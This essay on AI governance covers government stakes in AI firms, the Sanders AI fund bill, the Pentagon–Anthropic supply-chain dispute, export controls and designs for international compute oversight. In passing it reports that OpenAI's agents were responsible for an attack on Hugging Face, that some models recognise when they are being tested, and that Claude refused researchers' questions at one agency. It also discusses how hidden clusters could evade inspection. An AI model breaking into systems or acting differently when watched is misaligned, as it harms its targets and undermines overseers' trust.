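The OpenAI stake is only a proposal. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the government 5 percent of the company, worth $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that other leading AI companies put similar stakes into a government-run fund, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*. It is unclear whether OpenAI's shares would carry voting rights. Divided among about 340 million Americans, the stake would be worth about $125 per person.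 If a fund paid out 5 percent of its value a year, each person would get about $6 annually.

The government already has something like a non-voting stake in every profitable American company, because it taxes corporate profits at 21 percent. If a company earns $100 and distributes everything left after tax, the government receives $21. A 5 percent shareholding would add 5 percent of the remaining $79, or about $4. The shareholding has an advantage over the tax when a company loses money, as OpenAI does, because shares can gain value long before there is a profit to tax.

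Officials disagree about what to do with such shares. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* reports that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, would put them into investment accounts for American children, while the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, prefers a sovereign wealth fund. Around the start of October, Trump told TIME that he "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. In late November he said it was "probably not too late" for the government to own part of Nvidia. The government had not reached an agreement with OpenAI by then.

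Anthropic is now a public company, so the government could also buy its shares on the stock market. Anthropic was valued at almost $2 trillion when it went public, and at that valuation a 5 percent stake would cost nearly $100 billion. Buying the shares would not wrong anyone, but it would redistribute no wealth at first because taxpayers would pay what the shares were worth.

### Half of every large AI company

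On 18 June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate. The bill would give a public fund 50 percent of every large AI company, rather than 5 percent. It would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, chips and other AI computing equipment, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10^25 operations. It would therefore cover the owners of compute, and Nvidia, as well as AI developers.

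The companies would pay in newly issued shares. News reports call this a 50 percent tax on stock, which is easy to misread. Suppose a company has N shares and issues x new ones to the fund. The fund's part of the company is then

x / (N + x)

The bill requires the Treasury to hold 50 percent of all the shares after the payment, so the number of new shares, x, has to equal the number of existing shares, N. If x were only half of N, the fund would own 0.5N / 1.5N, or one third. A company with 100 shares would therefore issue another 100, and an investor who had owned 10 percent would be left with 5 percent. If the company's total value stayed the same, her holding would lose half its value.

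The tax would also apply whenever the company issued more shares, including shares it pays to employees. Suppose the company is worth $200 billion after the first payment and is owned equally by private shareholders and the fund. It then raises $20 billion from new investors to buy chips, which makes it worth $220 billion. The fund must still own half, or $110 billion, and the new investors expect shares worth the $20 billion they put in. That leaves the earlier private shareholders with $90 billion, $10 billion less than before. This would be a heavy burden on companies that depend on investors to pay for their data centres, and would encourage them to borrow instead.

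The fund would receive half of each class of shares, so founders could not keep control through shares with extra votes. If Meta spun off its AI business with the same classes of shares, Mark Zuckerberg, who has 61 percent of the votes in Meta, would have 30.5 percent in the new company. The fund would have 50 percent, enough to block any decision that requires a majority. It could usually win votes too, because the private shareholders could tie only if they all voted against it.

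A seven-member commission would cast the fund's votes. The president would nominate the members from lists drawn up by Senate and House leaders, and the Senate would have to confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party, and the president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. The commission would appoint as many directors to each company's board as the fund's shares allowed. These directors would promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of other shareholders, who could not sue them for it. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter and could not use them to coordinate competing companies.

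Companies that run both AI and other businesses would have ninety days to separate them. Google could not comply by making DeepMind independent and keeping its shares, because no company outside the AI industry could hold shares in the separated business. Read literally, the rule might even bar ordinary investment funds from holding shares, since managing investments is a business too. But the separated company could still own both data centres and models, so a cloud company could keep competing with its own customers.

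### Where the dividend would come from

Sanders expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a 5 percent annual dividend would initially pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is correct, since 5 percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people.

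It is less clear how the fund would raise the cash. Under the bill, the payments must not require the fund to sell shares, so most of the money would have to come from the companies' dividends. Since private shareholders would own the other half, the companies would have to distribute $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic were both losing money when Sanders introduced the bill. The commission could press profitable companies to pay out more, but those companies would then have less to spend on chips or safety research. The commission could also choose to sell shares, but it would gradually give up its votes by doing so.

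Sanders told the Associated Press that the public would not lose money "even if there is a bust in the bubble" (*Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI*, 2026). Taxpayers would have no investment to lose, since they would have paid nothing for the shares, but families who had come to rely on $1,000 a year would get $400 if the companies lost 60 percent of their value. Alaska's oil fund, which the bill cites as a model, paid each resident $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

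AFP judged in June that the bill had virtually no chance of passing. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it under the new Democratic majorities.

### A claim to income is not a claim to votes

The bill's findings rest mainly on the collective-contribution argument, which supports a claim to money better than a claim to control. That argument could justify the dividend, but not a vote on who may use a model or when to release it.

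The argument also fits the list of companies poorly. Nvidia sold chips to developers and did not need to copy anyone's novel to make them, yet it would give up the same half as OpenAI. Alaska is also a weak comparison, because the state owned the land its oil came from.

Sanders's second argument does concern control. He wants the public to have "a significant seat at the table" to prevent terrible things from happening to ordinary people. He is appealing to harm and political equality, which are better grounds for giving the public a vote. But neither requires taking half of the income, and doing so could make the votes less useful for preventing harm.

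If the commission blocked the release of a dangerous model and the companies lost a tenth of their value, the fund would lose $700 billion and every American's yearly payment would fall by about $100. A commissioner who expected voters to resent this might approve the model. Sanders's separate proposal to halt data-centre construction raises the same conflict, and he seemed stumped when Perticone asked him how the two bills fit together.

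Supporters of the bill could reasonably worry that money without votes would leave the public dependent on decisions it cannot influence. A regulator with no financial interest in the companies could address that worry better than a shareholder could. The fund could hold non-voting shares while a separate body had the power to stop dangerous computations. Critics of the bill have pointed out that Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which Sanders cites with approval, owns no more than 10 percent of any public company.

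### Emergency direction and the Anthropic dispute

A government can also take control of a business while its owners continue to receive an income. In December 1917 President Woodrow Wilson took over most American railways for the war, and the government ran them until March 1920. The shareholders kept ownership and received an annual payment based on the railways' average earnings in the three years before the takeover. In an emergency, a government could do the same with a data centre, deciding what ran there while paying a company such as Google or Oracle a guaranteed rent.

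Nationalisation would need legal authority. During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to run the country's steel mills to avert a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that he could not do this without authority from Congress. The Defense Production Act of 1950 allows the president to make companies put defence orders first, but it is far from clear that this power includes ordering a developer to remove a safeguard from its model.

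The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the closest the US government has come to directing how a frontier model may be used in war. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The Pentagon later wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. When negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain. His formal decision of 3 March 2026 relied on two statutes and barred Anthropic's products from defence contracts.

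Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, with opposite results. In August a federal court in California ruled that the designation under the first statute was invalid and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second statute by two votes to one. The majority found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory influence it through updates. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that officials feared deaths if it refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge disagreed with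 the majority's view that the second statute does not require the supplier to have bad intentions.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). A week later, 17 former national security officials from both parties' administrations supported the company. They argued that Hegseth had announced his conclusion first and found reasons afterwards. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026)). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*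 that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018.

The September ruling gives the Pentagon less than it wanted from Anthropic. Officials may refuse Claude and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but they may not order Anthropic to supply it or to change its terms. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that in November the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said the department was not using Claude for "war activities" or in its supply chain. He also complained that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, a broader list than the two uses Anthropic says it refused.

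An elected government, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations its army carries out. That does not entitle it to Anthropic's help with all of them, especially while it can buy similar models from OpenAI or Google. If Anthropic were the only possible supplier, the government would have a better case for compelling it to help, but it should do so under a statute that provides compensation and access to a court. The designation had a basis in statute and Anthropic could challenge it in court, but the laws behind it are for excluding risky suppliers and do not provide for compelling a company to help and paying it to do so.

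A government shareholding might not have settled the dispute either. If the Commerce Department held Anthropic's shares as it holds Intel's, the president could have used them to press the board to accept the Pentagon's terms. Under Sanders's bill, an independent commission would vote the shares instead, and it might well have backed Anthropic's refusal on public safety grounds. The effect of a shareholding therefore depends largely on which officials control the shares and whether the president can dismiss them.

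### Public title to fissile material

A government can also make itself the only lawful owner of a class of asset. The United States did this with fissile material, the enriched uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made a public commission the owner of all such material in the country and provided for fair compensation to anyone who already had some. A 1954 law let private companies build and own reactors under licence, but they had to lease their fuel from the government. Congress ended this monopoly in August 1964. Companies could then buy the fuel, though they still needed a licence to possess it.

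A similar law for AI would make every large stock of advanced chips public property. Google and Oracle would lease the chips back under conditions on who may use them and for what. If a company broke those conditions, the government could end the lease, which would be simpler than taking chips the company owned.

The American precedent is weaker than it looks, because the government took hardly anything from private owners in 1946. It had produced nearly all the country's fissile material itself during the war. Companies bought today's AI chips with their own or borrowed money, and the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property. At roughly $30,000 per H100-equivalent, the chips that the five hyperscalers owned at the end of 2025 would cost about $430 billion, excluding buildings and electricity supply. The true price would probably be lower, since many of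 those chips cost less than H100s for the same speed and have aged. Sanders avoids compensation by calling his levy an excise tax, but shareholders would almost certainly ask the courts to treat it as a taking.

Plutonium and AI chips are also dangerous in different ways. Plutonium is hazardous whoever holds it, and any that goes missing reduces the stock. Most AI chips do harmless work, and whether a computation is dangerous depends on the model and the instructions. Ownership of a finished model would be even harder to enforce, because a thief can copy it without removing the original.

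Under the Euratom Treaty of 1957, fissile material for civil use in Europe belongs to the European Atomic Energy Community, but this public ownership transfers very little. A company that lawfully possesses the material has an unlimited right to use and consume it, subject to inspections and safety rules, and bears any gain or loss in its value. If Europe made AI chips public property on these terms, officials could inspect them, but the operators would still use them and keep the income. An inspection law could achieve the same without changing who owns the chips.

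### Objections and replies

Thierer mainly objects that public shareholdings replace competition with political decisions. He argues that companies in a market find out which ideas work by trying them and sometimes failing. A government that owns part of the industry has to decide which firms to support and which applications to approve. He would deal with AI's problems through broad-based taxes or rules that apply to everyone.

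*How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) points out that a government stake in one company puts its competitors at a disadvantage, although some of them may have more promise. This is a strong objection to the Intel deal, in which officials chose one chip maker. Sanders can reply that his bill takes half of every company whose AI sales exceed a set threshold. But the threshold would also distort competition. A company with AI sales of $199 million would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would give up half its shares, so a successful start-up would have good reason to stop growing.

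Mike Masnick, the editor of Techdirt, objects more to who is asking for the shares. In Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), he describes OpenAI's offer as a payment to avoid attacks by Trump, and asks how the money would reach the public and who would suffer if share prices fell. Scott Lincicome of the libertarian Cato Institute calls the Intel deal "straight-up coercion" in The Daily Beast's *Trump Team’s Secret Ultimatum Exposed in Court*. He fears that companies will start making decisions to please the government. Trump says he made such deals "for the country", but that does not address how he obtained them. Sanders has a better answer, since his commissioners could not own AI shares, work for an AI company for five years after leaving office, or vote in secret. Those rules would reduce corruption, but they could not stop a president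 from threatening a company by other means, as happened at Intel.

David Sacks, an investor who was then Trump's adviser on AI, wrote in November 2025 that there would be no federal bailout for the industry. He argued that the country had at least five major frontier developers and that others would replace any that failed. He was rejecting public support for AI companies rather than shareholdings, but a government that owned half of OpenAI and paid its citizens from the proceeds would find it much harder to let the company go bankrupt. Sanders's bill forbids the fund to rescue a failing company. Congress could still do so with other money, and would have a reason to if a hundred million households were expecting a dividend.

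OpenAI has put forward ideas that involve no government shares. After the midterm elections, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, proposed tax incentives for people who learn to use AI and new ways for workers to share in companies' ownership and profits (Playtech's *OpenAI ar vrea să influențeze politicile pentru alegerile prezidențiale*). Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objects that none of this would oblige a company to share what it gains from automation. Thierer's broad-based tax would at least require companies to share those gains, without changing who holds voting power in them.

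## International ownership and control

Licences, size limits, public clusters and government shareholdings all leave final decisions to one country's companies or officials, so a customer in Paris whose company runs on Claude would still have no say. International proposals would give other countries part of the ownership, a vote, or at least secure access. The United States alone decides where many of the best chips may go, and in 2026 it showed that it can also cut off access to a model.

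### Export controls: one state decides for others

An export control forbids companies to send a product abroad without government permission. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) traces how the US extended such controls from chips to models. In October 2022 the US tightened controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, and it later extended them to countries that might pass chips on. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies got preferential access, countries under an arms embargo got almost no access, and the rest faced a limit on the computing power they could import. The rule also restricted exports of the weights, or internal numbers, of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Allies in the middle tier objected, and the Trump administration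 dropped the rule in May 2025, before its main requirements took effect.

The Trump administration's own rule, in force since 19 November 2026, targets rented chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a company based in China or another restricted country access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, so the threshold equals about 758 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives roughly 750.

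A training run the size of GPT-4's would take 750 H100s a little over two years, at 400 trillion operations per second each. A Chinese company can therefore rent enough computing capacity for experiments, but not for a competitive frontier model. It could rent from several data centres that each stay below the threshold, but a single large run would require linking them, and the rule counts linked sites together.

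The rule gives Washington some control over who may rent American chips in allied countries, but it does not ban the chips there, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A German cloud company may need American permission to serve a large Chinese customer, even if it owns its machines and the chips are already installed. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence now, but recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report monthly. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor can. The exemption may well reduce smuggling, but it also favours companies that already own most of the world's compute. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the Commerce Secretary may add countries to the list. The rule is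 open for public comment until 19 January 2027, so its details may change.

Control over a model takes effect faster than control over chips, because a developer can switch off a running service at once. Woodward and Rogoyski report that when the Commerce Department's June 2026 order led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, allied governments and firms that used the models got no notice and had no claim under their contracts. The department had published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies. On 26 June it exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. Foreign customers got Fable back on 1 July with tighter safeguards. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

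Woodward and Rogoyski compare the allies' position with their earlier dependence on GPS. For years the United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal, and after it stopped in 2000 it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with the United States. Doing the same with AI would probably cost more than the comparison suggests, because a navigation satellite works for many years, whereas a country with its own frontier model would soon need another to keep up.

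Export controls also do little to stop other producers. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, an open model that anyone with enough hardware can run. British and American government testers found that it broke through a simulated corporate network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models, tested with their safeguards off, succeeded six or seven times. An ally can use such a model as a fallback in case of another American order. But Beijing could restrict future releases, so the ally would be replacing some of its dependence on the United States with dependence on China.

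### Eight designs

International designs differ in which of these powers they would share. Three are named after existing bodies: CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory; Intelsat, the satellite organisation; and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The table describes how each type could work for AI.

| Design | Who owns the compute | Who votes | Who may use it | Enforcement |
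|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint laboratory, like CERN | Member states | Member states | Researchers whom members admit | The laboratory runs its own machines |
| Investor-owned body, like Intelsat | Investors, in proportion to use | Investors | Paying users | Terms of service |
| Inspectorate, like the IAEA | Present owners | Member states, on inspection rules | Owners and their customers | Inspections and reports |
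| Secure Chips Agreement | Present owners | States in the agreement | Buyers in certified states | No chips for other states |
| US-led allied partnership | Governments and companies | Partners, under US leadership | Partners | Control of sites and chip supply |
| Oxford blueprint | Mainly member states and their companies | Members, collectively | Members, with guaranteed access | Control of shared facilities |
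| Open global investment | Companies | Shareholders, within the host state's laws | Customers | The host state's laws |
| Agreement to halt development | Present owners | States in the agreement | Owners, for permitted computations | Monitoring of chips and research |

### Pooling money and machines

A joint laboratory makes the most sense for training. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, argue that countries could share the fixed cost of training a model that none of them could afford alone. Each could then run the model for its own citizens. The blueprint cites projections that the leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028. Ten equal partners would pay about $2 billion each.

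The proposed members are "AI bridge powers", countries with considerable skills and resources that are not at the frontier of AI. If they adopted American or Chinese systems on their own, the supplier could withhold the best capabilities, copy sensitive data or demand tougher terms. If they limited their use of those systems, their economies and armies might fall behind. Abecassis and colleagues believe a partnership could attract researchers back, since 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

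The partnership would have less computing power than this reasoning suggests it needs. Its largest planned assets are the five European gigafactories, with about 100,000 chips each. If each chip is twice as fast as an H100, the gigafactories would supply about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 57 percent of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. That would be enough to train a strong model, but OpenAI has since roughly tripled its annual spending on compute. Abecassis and colleagues concede that members would probably have to invest significantly more. They hope better methods will compensate, as they partly have for the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral.

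The blueprint's estimate of the starting position is also uncertain. It gives the United States about 75 percent of the world's AI compute, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. These shares come from Epoch AI's data on AI supercomputers, and the blueprint's chart shows only about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, while chip makers had sold roughly 20 million by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's broader estimate gives Chinese companies just over 5 percent. The bridge powers are far behind the United States in both sets of figures, but far behind China only in the blueprint's.

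In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield proposes that the United States lead its allies and private companies in carrying out joint frontier training runs at well-guarded sites. They would begin with a pilot project, invest more if it worked, and then absorb the remaining projects. Agreements with adversaries would come last. Allies would gain access to far more chips than they could acquire themselves, but after June 2026 they would also want to know whether Washington could cut them off from the joint model.

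Who would control jointly owned computing capacity depends mainly on the voting rule. Suppose ten countries join and the United States supplies 70 percent of the chips. If votes follow contributions, the United States can outvote all the others together. If each country has one vote, the other nine can decide what runs on mostly American machines, and Congress would probably refuse to pay for them. The partners could instead require both a majority of countries and a majority of contributed compute. Neither side could then act alone, though they might often fail to agree. Deadlock over starting a larger training run would be tolerable, but deadlock over stopping one would be dangerous, so stopping should require fewer votes.

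### Shares that follow use or investment

Intelsat linked ownership to use. Applied to a pool of compute, its rule would be

share of ownership = own use / total use

The five leading developers used about 6.13 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If they put that capacity into a common body, the rule would give these shares:

| Developer | Use (H100-equivalents) | Share of ownership |
|---|---|---|
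| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16.3% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10.0% |

OpenAI, which owns hardly any chips, would become the largest owner. If votes were proportional to shares, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would together have a majority. All five companies are American, so by this measure no other country would have a vote.

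The rule adjusts as demand changes. If OpenAI tripled its use while the others doubled theirs, its share would rise to 37 percent, and it would have to pay for a correspondingly larger part of the pool. This finances expansion fairly, but it is a poor way to restrain a dominant user, which gains votes by using more. The shares would also be different if the body counted the people who use the finished models. A German who asks ChatGPT a question would then count towards Germany's share, and OpenAI would be a supplier instead of the user. A treaty would have to define who counts as a user before anyone could calculate the votes.

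The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes "open global investment", which needs no joint international body. Private companies would continue to develop advanced AI, but people and governments everywhere could buy shares in them. The host country would still regulate and tax the companies. Bostrom sees an advantage in requiring both the company and its government to approve a project, since a state-run project would need only the government's approval.

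Open investment spreads income more than it spreads control. Anthropic went public at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, so a government that invested $2 billion at that valuation would own about a tenth of one percent. It would receive its share of any profits, but it could not have prevented the June order, which bound Anthropic regardless of what its shareholders wanted.

Critics also object that the design legitimises enormous gains for founders and early investors, some of whom may have made the world more dangerous. Bostrom's defenders reply that these people invested under the existing rules, and that the host government could tax very large fortunes more heavily. This addresses unfairness within the host country, but a farmer in Kenya would receive none of the revenue unless the host chose to share it.

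### Inspection, chip supply and a halt

An international inspectorate would leave the chips with their owners. Belfield suggests an International AI Agency that checks whether each country regulates its frontier developers properly. National AI safety institutes would first evaluate models together, and governments would then agree on safeguards at international summits. Monitoring would come next, followed by trial inspections of data centres. The agency would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, giving countries without large developers a reason to join.

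Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would penalize countries that lack a regulatory system certified by the agency by barring them from importing advanced chips. Each chip would have a unique identity in a registry, and inspectors would use random audits to track its ownership. Belfield considers this feasible because many steps in the AI supply chain are each carried out by only one to three companies. By comparison, each type of nuclear equipment that governments already control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

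Withholding chips as a penalty would work well against a country that imports all its chips. It would hardly bind the United States, which would be one of the main countries withholding them. An agreement among unequal states would also need other measures, such as a right for inspectors to enter American data centres on the same terms as those in other countries.

In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who regard superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, drafted an agreement under which governments would halt its development by restricting both chips and research. Scher (2026) explains in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that if governments controlled only compute, better algorithms and data would continue to produce stronger models from the same chips. Under the agreement, OpenAI could still run existing models for its customers,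 but it could not train more capable ones. The agreement would prohibit certain computations without transferring ownership or income, and governments would have to prove to each other that nobody was still carrying them out.

### What inspectors can establish

Inspectors can check where registered chips are and how many a data centre has connected. A registry would have to include old chips as well as new ones. Chips that smugglers had already moved would be the hardest to find.

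Once inspectors know the number of chips, they can calculate the largest run a site could have completed:

maximum operations = number of chips × speed of each × time

A site with 1,000 H100s and no links to other sites would need 117 days to perform the 2 × 10^25 operations used for GPT-4 if each chip ran at its maximum of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. At a more realistic 400 trillion, it would need about 19 months. Inspectors who know when the chips arrived can therefore rule out a run of that size for at least the first 117 days, without learning anything about the owner's software. After that, they need records or monitoring to tell whether the site has been training one large model or serving customers.

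For that purpose, inspectors could measure electricity use and data traffic, or have a program review the training code and report only suspected violations. Scher thinks that reviewing the training methods used on monitored machines would be especially valuable. Someone might develop a forbidden technique on a small hidden cluster, but would then want a large one to get the full benefit. Many promising ideas also fail at larger scale, so a secret project would have to risk using more chips to learn which ones work.

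Inspectors cannot rule out forbidden research. Scher cites a study of the new techniques used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these techniques with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 operations. Eight H100s, each running at 400 trillion operations per second, could perform that many operations in under four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size in the world.

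A secret data centre is the most serious problem for international control. Today a hidden project also needs skilled people, who might reveal it. If AI systems learn to do the research themselves, a hidden project will need only chips and a copy of a capable model. Tests of finished models cannot solve this problem, because testers would never receive a secret model. Even when testers have a model, they cannot prove an upper limit on what it could do, and some models now recognise when they are being tested.

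Scher lists 28 possible methods, and considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most useful for finding hidden projects. The US securities regulator offers a model for rewarding whistleblowers. It pays them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could also copy the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member request a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state. But no member has ever requested one, so it is hard to know whether a powerful government would let the inspectors in.

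Scher informally estimates that criminalizing such research would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative. Even if it is right, a government that feared losing a race would care more about whether its main rival was doing the remaining research.

### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China, the two governments whose agreement would matter most, have begun to talk, but more about incidents and military use than about compute. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry described it as a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a communication channel for incidents (Mint, *US-China AI hotline*). On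 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

Most recently, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's account that the presidents agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. In Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent adds that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The Chinese state news agency Xinhua quoted Xi as saying, more generally, that the countries should work together to keep AI under human control. The statements from Shenzhen do not explain how either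 army could check what the other was doing.

The incident channel may prove more useful, but it depends on what governments know. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in Voice of America's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI did not know for about a week that its agents were responsible, so if they had broken into a Chinese company instead, Washington could not have warned Beijing during that time.

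The dialogue has not settled the dispute over chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the November rule on remote access, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. Bessent said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the presidents were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

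### Concentrated power and personal liberty

An authority that could find every large data centre and stop any computation would be extremely powerful, and nobody could move out of its reach. If a few governments captured it, they could keep the best systems for themselves and forbid everyone else from building any.

Strict control would also threaten individual liberty. Scher's list includes lie detectors, sting operations against researchers, secure workplaces without personal phones, and software that monitors employees' computer use. It also includes programs that scan users' requests to AI systems for signs of forbidden research. If such a program checked a billion requests a day and wrongly flagged one in a million, human reviewers would read requests from up to a thousand innocent people every day. Some might be journalists or opponents of the government. Scher acknowledges that, without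 adequate safeguards, officials could misuse these methods for political repression, surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research.

Defenders reply that governments can limit what inspectors see. An automated review could report that a piece of code breaks the rules without revealing the rest of it. A search could require a warrant from an international judge whom the host country has accepted. Whistleblower programmes intrude on very few people. Defenders can add that AI is already concentrated in a handful of companies, which also scan their users' requests and make decisions that foreign citizens cannot appeal.

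These replies are convincing for very large data centres. Belfield expects international rules to concern the 5 to 10 biggest companies, and inspectors could monitor those without entering anyone's home. The replies become weaker as the limit on compute falls. Eight H100s cost about $240,000, which a small company or university department can afford, so a ban on research at that scale would require governments to watch many people who intend no harm. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers could contribute to frontier AI, and a broad definition that included all software engineers would cover tens of millions. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone may still accept that much surveillance, but anyone who thinks the danger is much lower should prefer a high limit and accept that a few small projects will escape notice.

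### Rivals outside the agreement

The United States may not want any such authority. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A country that stopped developing AI while a rival continued might lose its lead and gain little safety.

Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, argues that scholars who write that "we" need global rules seldom explain why the states and companies that hold the power would create them. When governments discussed the matter at a United Nations summit in 2024, they had no interest in an ambitious institution and no money for one. He argues that major international bodies have usually followed disasters, as the IAEA followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But governments can sometimes act quickly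 without a disaster, as they did with the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

Defenders have a different reply for each design. Belfield would reward countries for joining with access to chips, which should persuade most importers. China is harder to persuade this way because it also makes its own chips. The bridge powers could start without Washington or Beijing, since they want to reduce their own dependence and can do so whoever else joins. An inspectorate could also begin with a few willing countries. In his review of a book by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, Chesterman finds similar hopes for small groups of like-minded states, but doubts they have time to establish norms.

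A halt cannot start small in the same way, because its value depends on the leading developers stopping together. Its defenders point out that hostile governments have verified agreements before. In nuclear arms treaties from the 1970s onwards, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, promised not to interfere with each other's monitoring. A government could similarly watch for new data centres and report its suspicions to inspectors. But missiles are easier to find than the few chips that AI research may need. A limit on very large training runs therefore has a better chance of lasting than a ban on all research that might lead to superintelligence.

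### States without compute

Many countries might have to obey an international authority without having any influence over it. In 2024 the United Nations estimated that only seven states, the members of the G7, had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while a hundred other states had joined none (Chesterman). Several of the designs would repeat this pattern. Under Intelsat's rule, a country that used no compute would get no shares. Open investment would favour those with money, and the Oxford partnership would favour those with AI skills to contribute.

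Defenders of unequal votes can argue that those who pay for a facility should decide how to run it. They can also offer other countries benefits instead of votes, as Belfield does by giving his agency a duty to share access. Shared access would greatly help a hospital in a country with no data centres. But the hospital would depend on the goodwill of the members who could vote to end the service, much as Anthropic's European customers depended on the Commerce Department in June.

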